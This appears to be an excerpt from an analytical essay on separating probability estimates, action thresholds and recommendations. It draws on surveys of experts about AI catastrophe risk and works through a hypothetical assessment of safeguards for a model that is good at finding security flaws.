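The evidence isn't enough to tell whether an expert's sincere belief of 20% is accurate or inflated by the severity of the outcome. Telling the two apart would take a long record of forecasts about catastrophes, some of which had happened, from people who weren't trying to prevent them. A reader can more easily find out which outcomes the expert's figure includes and at what probability she would want governments to act. If she would want them to act at 1%, her recommendation is the same whether the true figure is 20% or 5%.

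## Surveys that ask about AI risk and about action separately

Some surveys of AI risk now ask experts directly at what probability they would want governments to act. Surveys can ask for a respondent's probability estimate, the highest risk they would accept, or a recommendation. The recommendation depends on the estimate, the acceptable risk, and whether the respondent thinks the proposed action would work. People who disagree about what to do may therefore disagree about any of these, and a survey that asks only for recommendations can't show which.

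### A probability and a limit from the same people

*IST launches the AI Risk Barometer project* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2025) lists policymakers' "risk appetites given tradeoffs" among the things the think tank wanted to measure. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. The team invited 350 people through professional networks and participants' suggestions, and 111 completed the survey between 30 April and 15 July 2026. Of these, 87% have worked for the US government. The Forecasting Research Institute advised on the questions, and the Future of Life Institute supported the project. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. The respondents are not a random sample, and they probably include a larger share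 of people who worry about AI than the profession as a whole.

One question asked how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe killing more than 10 million people before 2050. In the report, 26% of respondents put the probability at 10% or higher. The Institute for Security and Technology's press release *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) reports that 40% put it at 5% or higher.

Another question was how high a risk of catastrophe respondents would accept in return for leading the world in AI, given the economic and strategic gains. Of the respondents, 35% set the limit below 1% and 26% set it at 5% or more, including 12% who would accept 20% or more. Another 24% were too uncertain to name a limit.

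Only 56 people gave definite answers to both questions. Of these, 25 put the probability of catastrophe in a higher range than their limit, 9 in the same range, and 22 in a lower one. The survey's headline result, that 61% rated the risk at or above their own limit, combines the first two groups. These 34 people are 31% of all respondents. Even if the 56 were a random sample, the 95% interval for the 61% figure would run from about 48% to 74%.

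The nine people in the middle are hard to classify, because someone who expects a 2% risk and would accept 4% can fall in the same range as someone who expects 4% and would accept 2%. The exact wording of the question might settle the matter, but Tkeshelashvili and colleagues paraphrase it in two ways. In the text, the limit is the most risk society should accept, while in a chart caption it is the level at which pursuing leadership becomes unacceptable. Under the caption's wording, anyone whose estimate and limit fall in the same range is already over the limit. Under the text's wording, only 45% clearly are, so the title of another chart, which puts "most experts" above their own threshold, is wrong.

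Later summaries introduced other errors. The press release says that 33% of respondents expected AI to escape human control within ten years, but 33% was the median probability that respondents gave. If all of them had said 33%, none of them would have expected it to happen. According to Mauro (2026), in *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*, the lead author described the 61% at the launch as being about losing control of AI, although the question covered any catastrophe caused by AI.

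The 61% does have an advantage over a comparison of group averages, because it comes from comparing each person's probability with her own limit. Suppose three people put the risk at 1%, 2% and 6%, and would accept 20%, 1% and 5% respectively. The median risk is 2% and the median limit is 5%, which suggests that the group finds the risk acceptable, but two of the three think the risk is above their limit.

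A respondent may think the risk is higher than she would accept, but that doesn't settle what she should recommend. Suppose she would accept a 2% risk for the benefits of leadership and thinks the risk is 5%. If other countries would build the same systems anyway, giving up leadership might reduce the risk only to 4%. That would remove one percentage point of risk, while the benefits are worth two points to her, so she should want to press on. The survey did not ask how much of the risk would remain if the US gave up its lead.

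This may help explain why the answers to a third question were so evenly divided. Asked to choose between speed and safety in AI development, 38% of respondents preferred a balance, 32% favoured safety and 29% favoured speed. But one person may take "balanced" to mean slowing down, while another takes it to mean carrying on as now.

### Which catastrophe, and by when

Other surveys ask for probabilities but not for a limit. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a May and June 2026 survey that asked its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) about two scenarios. In the slow one, AI is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks.

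*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study of 272 experts and 24 risks. In a Delphi study, experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and may then revise their answers. Each expert spread their probability over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic.

In February 2026, organizers of a summit on existential risk surveyed 59 of the AI safety leaders attending. In 2023, the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers, and 1,321 of them estimated the probability of "future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" (quoted in Kestin and Soares, 2026, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*).

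| Panel | Event | By | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| National security practitioners | AI causes a catastrophe that kills more than 10 million people | 2050 | 40% of respondents gave at least 5% |
| LEAP experts | AI causes the deaths of more than 10% of people within five years | 2050 | Median 1% if progress is slow, 5% if rapid |
| LEAP experts | The same | 2100 | Median 2% if progress is slow, 10% if rapid |
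| LEAP experts | An AI-driven event kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage | 2050 | Median 62% |
| Delphi panel | AI's dangerous capabilities cause more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable harm to society | 2030 | Mean 21.5% |
| AI safety leaders | Human extinction or permanent disempowerment | 2100 | Median 25%, mean 34% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment | No date | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |

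The LEAP experts' answers for the same year range from 1% to 62%, depending on the event and the scenario. Definitions that list alternative outcomes are the easiest to misreport. Axios summarized the Delphi result as a one-in-five chance of dangerous weapons capabilities or mass harm "that could kill millions", but an expert could also have been thinking of a financial loss. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their definitions of a given level may not be equally severe across types of harm. They also note that 10%, the cutoff in their best-known result, is only a reference level for comparing risks, so it is not a limit on what the experts would accept.

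The LEAP figures are conditional on scenarios, so getting a single probability also requires knowing how likely each scenario is. If slow and rapid progress were the only possibilities, and an expert gave rapid progress a 30% chance, her probability of catastrophe by 2100 would be 0.3 × 10% + 0.7 × 2% = 4.4%. Someone deciding whether to slow AI down needs the difference between the scenarios, which is at most eight percentage points by 2100. The reduction in risk from slowing down would be smaller than that difference if slow-progress worlds are also safer for reasons that such a policy would not reproduce.

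In the Delphi study, experts also considered a second scenario, in which organizations and governments adopt pragmatic safeguards. Under this scenario, the number of risks with an estimated chance of catastrophe above 10% fell from 18 to five. This comparison comes closer to what a decision-maker needs, because it shows what experts think an action would achieve.

In one LEAP question, experts forecast government action rather than recommending it. The median expert gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. An expert who thought such a restriction unwise could still give it a 90% chance.

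The AI safety leaders gave their probabilities and, separately, said whether people who work on existential risk should spend more or less on each problem. They leaned slightly towards spending less on preventing misaligned AI from taking over, even though their median probability of extinction or disempowerment was 25%. The two answers are compatible, because a leader may think a danger is large but that work on it is already better funded than work on other dangers, such as people using AI to seize power.

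### Median or mean

On the 2023 question, the median was 5%, and the mean was higher, at 16.2%, because a minority gave very high answers. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* describes headlines reporting that researchers think there is a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity. The median shows only that half of the respondents gave 5% or more.

The median describes the typical respondent. An official who wants to minimize expected loss needs her own probability that the event will happen, after taking the panel's answers into account. If she thinks each of the n answers is equally likely to be the right one, her probability is

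(p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ)/n

which is the mean. This is the same calculation as averaging an analyst's models by their weights. With an action threshold of 10%, the official should act on the mean of 16.2% but would not act on the median of 5%.

Equal weights are an assumption, though. Suppose 90 experts say 1% and ten say 90%. The median is 1% and the mean is 9.9%, almost all of it from the ten. If the official learns that the ten misread the question, she should leave them out. If they understand the systems better than the others, she should give them more than a tenth of the weight. She should not choose the mean merely because it is higher and therefore safer, since that would count caution twice if her threshold already allows for it.

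Different ways of combining experts' answers give different results. If three experts say 1%, 5% and 60%, the median is 5% and the mean is 22%. Averaging the logarithms of their odds, which reduces the influence of the highest answer, gives about 8.5%. An official might prefer this last method to the mean if she regards the answers as three imperfect readings of the same evidence, but she would need some reason to think that their errors fit that description.

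An official has less reason to adopt a panel's limits than its probabilities. An expert's probability is evidence about the world, while her limit also reflects how much she cares about the benefits and harms. A survey that asks for both lets an official combine the panel's probabilities with a limit that the official sets and is accountable for.

Average severity ratings can also hide differences that matter for a decision. In the Delphi study, dangerous capabilities and competitive dynamics (companies or states racing to deploy AI) both have a mean severity of 3.49 out of 5, but their chances of catastrophe are 21.5% and 16.6%. Averaging the ratings treats every step on the scale as equally large, although "substantial" harm stops at 99 casualties and catastrophic harm starts above a million deaths. Saeri and colleagues published their data, so an official could multiply the probability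 of each severity level by her own estimate of the loss at that level.

### Objections to the 2023 survey

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in the AI Impacts survey. He told Scientific American that many questions came from an "AI-doomer" perspective, and that some required respondents to assume that machines would eventually outperform humans at every task. Answers to those questions are conditional, like the LEAP figures, so a headline that leaves out that condition overstates the risk. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher who took part and regretted it, objected that the survey didn't specify how extinction would happen.

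Katja Grace, who co-led the survey, replied that it is important to know whether most AI researchers consider existential risk a concern, though not to the exclusion of everything else. Critics also pointed to the group's funding from effective altruists, whose movement has campaigned on existential risk. Grace answered that she had written a detailed account of the arguments against AI causing extinction, and that her colleagues' views vary more than people think.

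Her reply justifies asking the question, but it does not resolve Dietterich's doubt that respondents had analysed the risk carefully. The survey did not ask them to give reasons for their predictions. The Delphi study and LEAP both collect written reasons, which at least show whether respondents had the same event in mind.

About 20,000 researchers received an invitation and roughly 14% responded. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethicist, suspected that the respondents would be people with less email or a stronger wish to be heard. Grace's team had invited authors from more conferences than before to make the sample more representative, though Mitchell noted that the survey still left out the main conferences on AI ethics.

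Kestin and Soares later asked the audience of a talk at Harvard a version of the same question. Soares, who gave the talk, leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and argues that advanced AI threatens human extinction. Among the 89 people who answered both before and after the talk, the median answer moved from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range. The audience had chosen to attend, and the new version included the assumption that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded, so the difference between their answers and the researchers' 5% can't be attributed to any one cause.

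The new version also replaced free answers with seven ranges, the lowest being "under 5%". Someone who thinks the risk is one in 10,000 would choose the same range as someone who thinks it is 4%, although an official with a 1% threshold for action should treat these estimates very differently.

### Statements that mix belief and evaluation

For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed 1,090 AI researchers and engineers, and the 111 who replied rated their agreement with nine statements. 43% agreed that "catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated", but 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about such risks. If everyone rated both statements, at least 20% agreed with both.

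The answers don't conflict, since "overstated" compares the risk with what other people claim. Someone who puts the risk at 5% may think it overstated because she often hears estimates of 50%, and still think 5% deserves serious concern. Someone who mostly hears people dismiss the risk could disagree with the first statement while putting the risk at 1%. Answers to that statement reflect both a respondent's own estimate of the risk and her impression of the public debate.

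Another statement, that artificial general intelligence is "too far away to be worth worrying about", combines a forecast date with a judgment about how far ahead to plan. Two people who both expect it in 2050 can give opposite answers. By contrast, the statement "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", which 35% agreed with, is a claim about the world.

Statements about priorities also mix belief and evaluation. Kestin and Soares asked their audience whether reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Before the talk, 93% agreed, but only 57% put the risk at 40% or more, so at least 36% of the audience agreed while putting the risk below 40%. People can agree with this statement at almost any credence, because one person may want action at 1% and another only at 50%.

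### A design that keeps the answers apart

The proposed questions below ask for a credence, then an action threshold, then a recommendation. Researchers would have to test them before relying on them. The event is a catastrophe before the end of 2050 in which AI causes the deaths of more than 10 million people within a five-year period. The policy is a two-year delay to the most powerful AI models.

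| What the question elicits | Example wording |
|---|---|
| Credence | "What is the probability of this catastrophe if governments and companies act as you expect them to? Do not add a margin for caution. If you are torn between several figures, give their average, weighted by how plausible you find each one." |
| Effect of the policy | "What would the probability be if governments imposed the delay?" |
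| Action threshold | "Suppose the delay were certain to prevent the catastrophe. What is the lowest probability of catastrophe at which you would support it?" |
| Recommendation | "Taking everything into account, should governments impose the delay? What is your main reason?" |

The first question explicitly asks for the weighted average, so that someone torn between 1% and 10% doesn't report the top of her range. This wording matters because scoring rules give little incentive for accuracy about such rare events. Respondents should type a number rather than choose a range, since ranges hide small probabilities.

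Suppose a respondent answers 6%, 4% and 1% to the first three questions. The delay would remove two percentage points of risk, more than her threshold of one point, so she should support it. If she instead puts the probability with the delay at 5.5%, the delay would remove only half a point, and she should oppose it even though 6% is far above 1%. If her recommendation differs from what her figures imply, the reason she gives may explain the difference. For example, she may distrust the government that would enforce the delay. The survey should leave such answers as they are, because forcing people to be consistent would encourage them to adjust their probabilities to fit their politics.

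Survey questions about dates should ask for named percentiles, and the form should immediately flag years that are out of order so that respondents can correct them. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues asked for the years by which respondents saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of advanced AI. Two people gave the years in reverse order, and 17 others gave years that were out of order in some other way.

To test whether question order matters, researchers can randomly assign half of the respondents to make their recommendation before giving their probabilities. They should compare the two halves on both the average credence and the gap in credence between people who support a delay and people who oppose one. The average could stay the same even if order matters, because people who have just recommended a delay may raise their probabilities to justify it, while people who have just opposed one may lower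 theirs. If the gap is wider when the recommendation comes first, answering that question has influenced the probabilities.

Small surveys can reliably detect only large effects. Suppose the natural logarithms of respondents' odds have a standard deviation of 2, so that about two-thirds of respondents are within a factor of seven of the typical odds. With 111 people, researchers would have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of question order only if it roughly tripled the typical odds. Detecting a 50% increase with the same probability would take about 760 people, a little over a quarter of the number who answered the 2023 survey.

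## How to publish an estimate and a cautious recommendation side by side

An organization can keep its own risk assessments as clear as the survey questions above by publishing five things separately:

1. the event and the period it covers
2. the probability of the event or, for a quantity such as a date, the distribution or a named functional of it
3. the cost of acting and the cost of failing to act, and who bears each
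4. the action threshold that follows from those costs
5. the recommendation

Suppose an AI company plans to release a model that is good at finding security flaws, and an analyst has to advise whether to add extra safeguards first. Her assessment might read as follows (the figures are hypothetical).

| Part | Assessment |
|---|---|
| Event and period | During 2027, someone uses the model to carry out a cyberattack that does more than $1 billion of damage and that they could not have carried out without it |
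| Estimate | 3% without the extra safeguards and 0.6% with them. The 3% is the mean of three models that give 1%, 3% and 8%, with weights of 50%, 30% and 20% |
| Costs | The safeguards cost the company $40 million. An attack would do $2.5 billion of damage on average, nearly all of it to other people, and the safeguards would stop four attacks in five |
| Threshold | $40 million / (0.8 × $2.5 billion) = 2% |
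| Recommendation | Add the safeguards, because 3% is above 2% |

The safeguards cost $40 million and would prevent an expected $60 million of damage (3% × $2 billion). The assessment gives two probabilities because following the recommendation lowers the company's risk, and anyone planning for 2027 then needs the 0.6% figure.

The estimate has to state the period it covers. Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, point out that harm can be improbable in any one interaction with an AI system but probable over a year. If people have a billion independent conversations with the model in 2027, a 3% chance of harm that year is about one in 33 billion per conversation. Both figures are correct, but a reader who saw only the per-conversation figure would probably ignore it.

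The company would have a much higher threshold if it counted only its own losses, as the factory manager did when ignoring the damage downstream. If it would pay only $100 million of the damage from an attack, its threshold would be 50%. The analyst counted everyone's losses to get the 2% threshold, and the company can dispute that choice without disputing the 3% estimate.

### What would reverse the recommendation

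The threshold lies inside the range of the models, so a bare "1% to 8%" would not tell the board what to do. The analyst can show how far each figure would have to move, with the others unchanged, to reverse her advice:

- The safeguards cost more than $60 million.
- They stop fewer than about 53% of attacks.
- An attack does less than about $1.7 billion of damage on average.
- New evidence rules out the 8% model. The other two, with their weights scaled up to 100%, then give 1.75%.

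The last item shows where more research would help. A test that showed whether the 8% model is right would be worth up to $4 million, because there is an 80% chance it would let the company skip safeguards that cost $5 million more than the damage they would be expected to prevent.

### A single figure of 20%

Suppose the analyst fears that the board will ignore an estimate of 3%, so she publishes only "20%". The board adds the safeguards, as it would have done anyway. The table shows what happens when people use her figure for other decisions.

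| Decision | Using 3% | Using 20% | Effect of the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board: add the safeguards? | Yes | Yes | None |
| Board: add the safeguards, or a $90 million package that stops every attack? | Safeguards | Package | $35 million worse on average |
| Insurer: fair premium for $100 million of cover, with the safeguards in place | $0.6 million | $4 million | Customers overpay or go without cover |
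| Government: pay to prevent this risk, or a 6% risk with the same costs? | The other risk | This risk | $60 million worse on average |

The merged figure of 20% misleads even the board once it has a third option. The stricter package costs $50 million more than the safeguards and would prevent another $500 million of damage if an attack occurred, so the upgrade is worth buying only if the probability of an attack is above 10%. At 20%, the safeguards also look worthwhile by a wide margin, which hides the case for the test.

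### Guidance that separates the parts

US intelligence agencies have rules for the first two parts. *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence usually called ICD 203, forbids analysts to let policy preferences influence their judgments. Analysts must express likelihood in one of seven bands, from "almost no chance" (1–5%) to "almost certain" (95–99%). They may separately state their confidence, which depends on the quality and quantity of the evidence. They may not put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, because readers could confuse the two. A reader told of "low confidence in a 3% chance" might well conclude that the risk is below 3%, when weak evidence could equally mean that it is higher.

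These rules followed the 9/11 attacks and a flawed 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes, which led Congress to require in 2004 that evaluators check whether intelligence products properly express uncertainty, according to the National Intelligence University. The Defense Intelligence Agency had already tried using percentages in two of its main product lines in 1976, according to the CIA.

The analyst in the example should use percentages too. The directive's term "almost no chance" covers both a 1% risk, at which the company should not add the safeguards, and a 3% risk, at which it should. ODNI's requirement to identify, where appropriate, developments that would change a judgment is more useful to her. Her list of reversals identifies such developments for both the estimate and the recommendation.

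The economist Charles Manski, who co-wrote the study comparing forecasters' point predictions with their own probabilities, has long criticized "incredible certitude", meaning exact predictions that rest on weak assumptions. His *Communicating uncertainty in policy analysis* (2019) describes exact predictions of policy outcomes as routine and expressions of uncertainty as rare. His *Policy analysis with incredible certitude* (2011) lists six such practices, including "conflating science and advocacy", which fairly describes the 20% figure. Another, "duelling certitudes", would arise here if the company published 1% and its critics published 8%, each as an exact figure. The five-part format instead puts both models in one line with their weights.

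Manski's criticism also applies to the analyst's assessment. She gives a range for the probability of an attack but a single figure for how many attacks the safeguards would stop, which may be just as uncertain. Reporting the 53% break-even point partly makes up for this, since a reader who doubts the safeguards can see how much doubt would change the recommendation.

Guidance on presenting AI risk estimates is less developed. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) find no specific guidance on making them useful for decisions while still representing uncertainty faithfully. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI lets developers express a risk as a word such as "moderate", as a pair such as "unlikely" and "high impact", or as ranges of probability and damage in euros. Only the numerical ranges can be compared with a cost-based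 threshold.

Several reviewers want developers to state such thresholds. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) says developers should ideally express the risk they will tolerate as an "X% chance of Y amount" of deaths or economic damage. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) urges Anthropic to replace qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones tied to risk. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026) proposes a six-part "AI Risk Report Card" for presenting an assessment concisely, but acknowledges that nobody has tested its usefulness. Nobody has tested the usefulness of the five-part format either.

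Some of the guidance makes it easy to count caution twice. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) suggests that developers compare either the mean or the upper end of the confidence interval with the threshold, but these can fall on opposite sides of it. If the analyst gave the 8% model a weight of 5% and the 1% model a weight of 65%, her mean would be 1.95%, just under the threshold, while the upper end of her range would still be 8%. The mean is the right figure to compare with a threshold based on costs, because that threshold already includes the caution.

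The EU Code also requires a safety margin for uncertainties such as abilities that tests failed to reveal and safeguards that attackers get around. If the analyst's 8% estimate already accounts for hidden abilities, lowering the threshold for the same reason would count them twice. She should state which uncertainties the estimate covers and use the margin only for the others.

### How readers respond to ranges

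Officials often worry that admitting uncertainty will reduce the public's trust in them. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) tested this in four online experiments, reported in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*. Some participants read a number on its own, such as UK unemployment. Others also read a numerical range, or a statement that the figure could be higher or lower. Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023) ran similar experiments with COVID-19 figures, reported in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*. The table shows how trust changed compared with the number alone, in standard deviations.

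| Study | People | Trust in the number: range | Trust in the number: sentence | Trust in the source: range | Trust in the source: sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| van der Bles and colleagues, four experiments combined | 4,249 | −0.15 | −0.55 | −0.03 (not significant) | −0.21 |
| Kerr and colleagues, 12 countries | 10,519 | −0.11 | −0.19 | Not significant | −0.09 |
| Kerr and colleagues, UK | 2,309 | Not significant | −0.25 | Not significant | Not significant |

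A range slightly reduced trust in the number or had no detectable effect on it, and did not measurably reduce trust in the people who produced the number. A vague sentence reduced trust more. The UK study comes closest to testing a risk forecast, because half its participants read a prediction of 591 deaths a day for the following week, with a range of 371 to 1,081. The effect of a range on trust did not differ detectably between that prediction and an estimate of current deaths.

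Van der Bles and colleagues also tested a range on the BBC News website, with 1,531 readers. Those who saw that unemployment was 3.9% "(between 3.7% and 4.1%)" thought the figure was slightly less certain (by 0.19 standard deviations) than those who saw 3.9% alone. Trust in the figure and in the statisticians did not differ significantly between the two groups.

The details suggest how to write the second part of an assessment. In one experiment, a range significantly reduced trust in the number only when it appeared without a central figure. Neither adding the word "estimated" nor doubling the width of a range made a detectable difference to how uncertain the number seemed. Readers may therefore not notice that 1% to 8% is wide, so the analyst should tell them that it includes values above and below the threshold.

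In a less reassuring experiment cited by Kerr and colleagues, people trusted scientists less after reading a forecast of COVID-19 deaths given as a range. The review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* describes studies in which between 25% and 49% of participants took ranges as a sign of honesty and competence, while between 8% and 20% took them as a sign of the opposite. The experiments in the table measured trust and perceived uncertainty, not whether people made better decisions, and none paired a small probability of disaster with a recommendation.

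### When only one number gets through

*Advice for the government on communicating uncertainty* (Jessica, 2022) observes that agencies tend to publish single numbers out of habit or because they think audiences expect them. Even when they publish more, a headline may include only one figure, as happened with the UK's pandemic scenario. This is a good reason to put the estimate and the recommendation in one sentence: "We advise adding the safeguards because we put the chance of a major attack at 3%, and they are worth their cost whenever that chance is above 2%." If a journalist reports only the 3%, readers still have an honest estimate.

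Some audiences need only the recommendation. *The principles and methods behind EFSA's Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis*, which explains the European Food Safety Authority's approach, discusses officials who want to hear "safe" or "not safe" instead of a probability. It explains that "safe" implies an acceptable level of certainty, so assessors can give a plain verdict once someone has defined that level. The company's board could also receive just the word "protect", with the other four parts available to anyone who wants to check it.

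### Bargaining over the threshold

Publishing both numbers lets a company see how far it has to lower the estimate. If it can bring 3% down to 1.9%, it avoids spending $40 million. Gasiola and colleagues call this manipulation "risk hacking". For example, a company might adopt a method that assigns zero probability to any harm not yet observed, which would also give it a reason to collect less data.

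Companies would still bargain if the threshold were left out. A company could correctly attack a merged figure of 20% as exaggerated. When the parts are separate, it has to dispute something specific, such as whether the safeguards cost more than $60 million, which an accountant can check. A regulator can also set the costs and the threshold first, then have someone with no stake in the release estimate the probability. Gasiola and colleagues recommend requiring estimates under several interpretations of probability, which makes it harder to pick the most convenient one.

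These measures can't remove the incentive to bias the estimate, particularly when the company holds most of the evidence. If a regulator expects companies to understate risks by a third, it can openly lower the threshold by a third. Companies may respond by understating more, but outsiders can see the allowance and compare it with audit findings.

### When a low probability sounds like a reason to do nothing

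Some readers will see 3% and ignore the rest. An analyst can make the figure harder to dismiss without changing it, for example by pointing out that 3% is slightly more than the chance of rolling a double six, and that few people would risk losing $2 billion on a double six to save $40 million. She can also put the recommendation first and argue for it as forcefully as she likes.

Exaggerating might persuade more people the first time, but the analyst would soon lose credibility. Suppose she publishes 20% for each of 20 independent risks whose true probability is 3%. There is a 54% chance that none of the events happens, compared with about 1% if her published figures were right. Readers who notice will discount her next warning, even if the risk really is 20% that time.

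*What is the role of scientists in meeting the environmental challenges* warns that conflating scientists' research with their advocacy could reduce trust in science, but that staying out of advocacy may damage their credibility just as much when they judge a threat to be extreme. The five-part format lets the analyst campaign for the safeguards while keeping her estimate at 3%. It will still fail with a board that ignores every risk below 10%, but then she should challenge the board's threshold rather than change her estimate.
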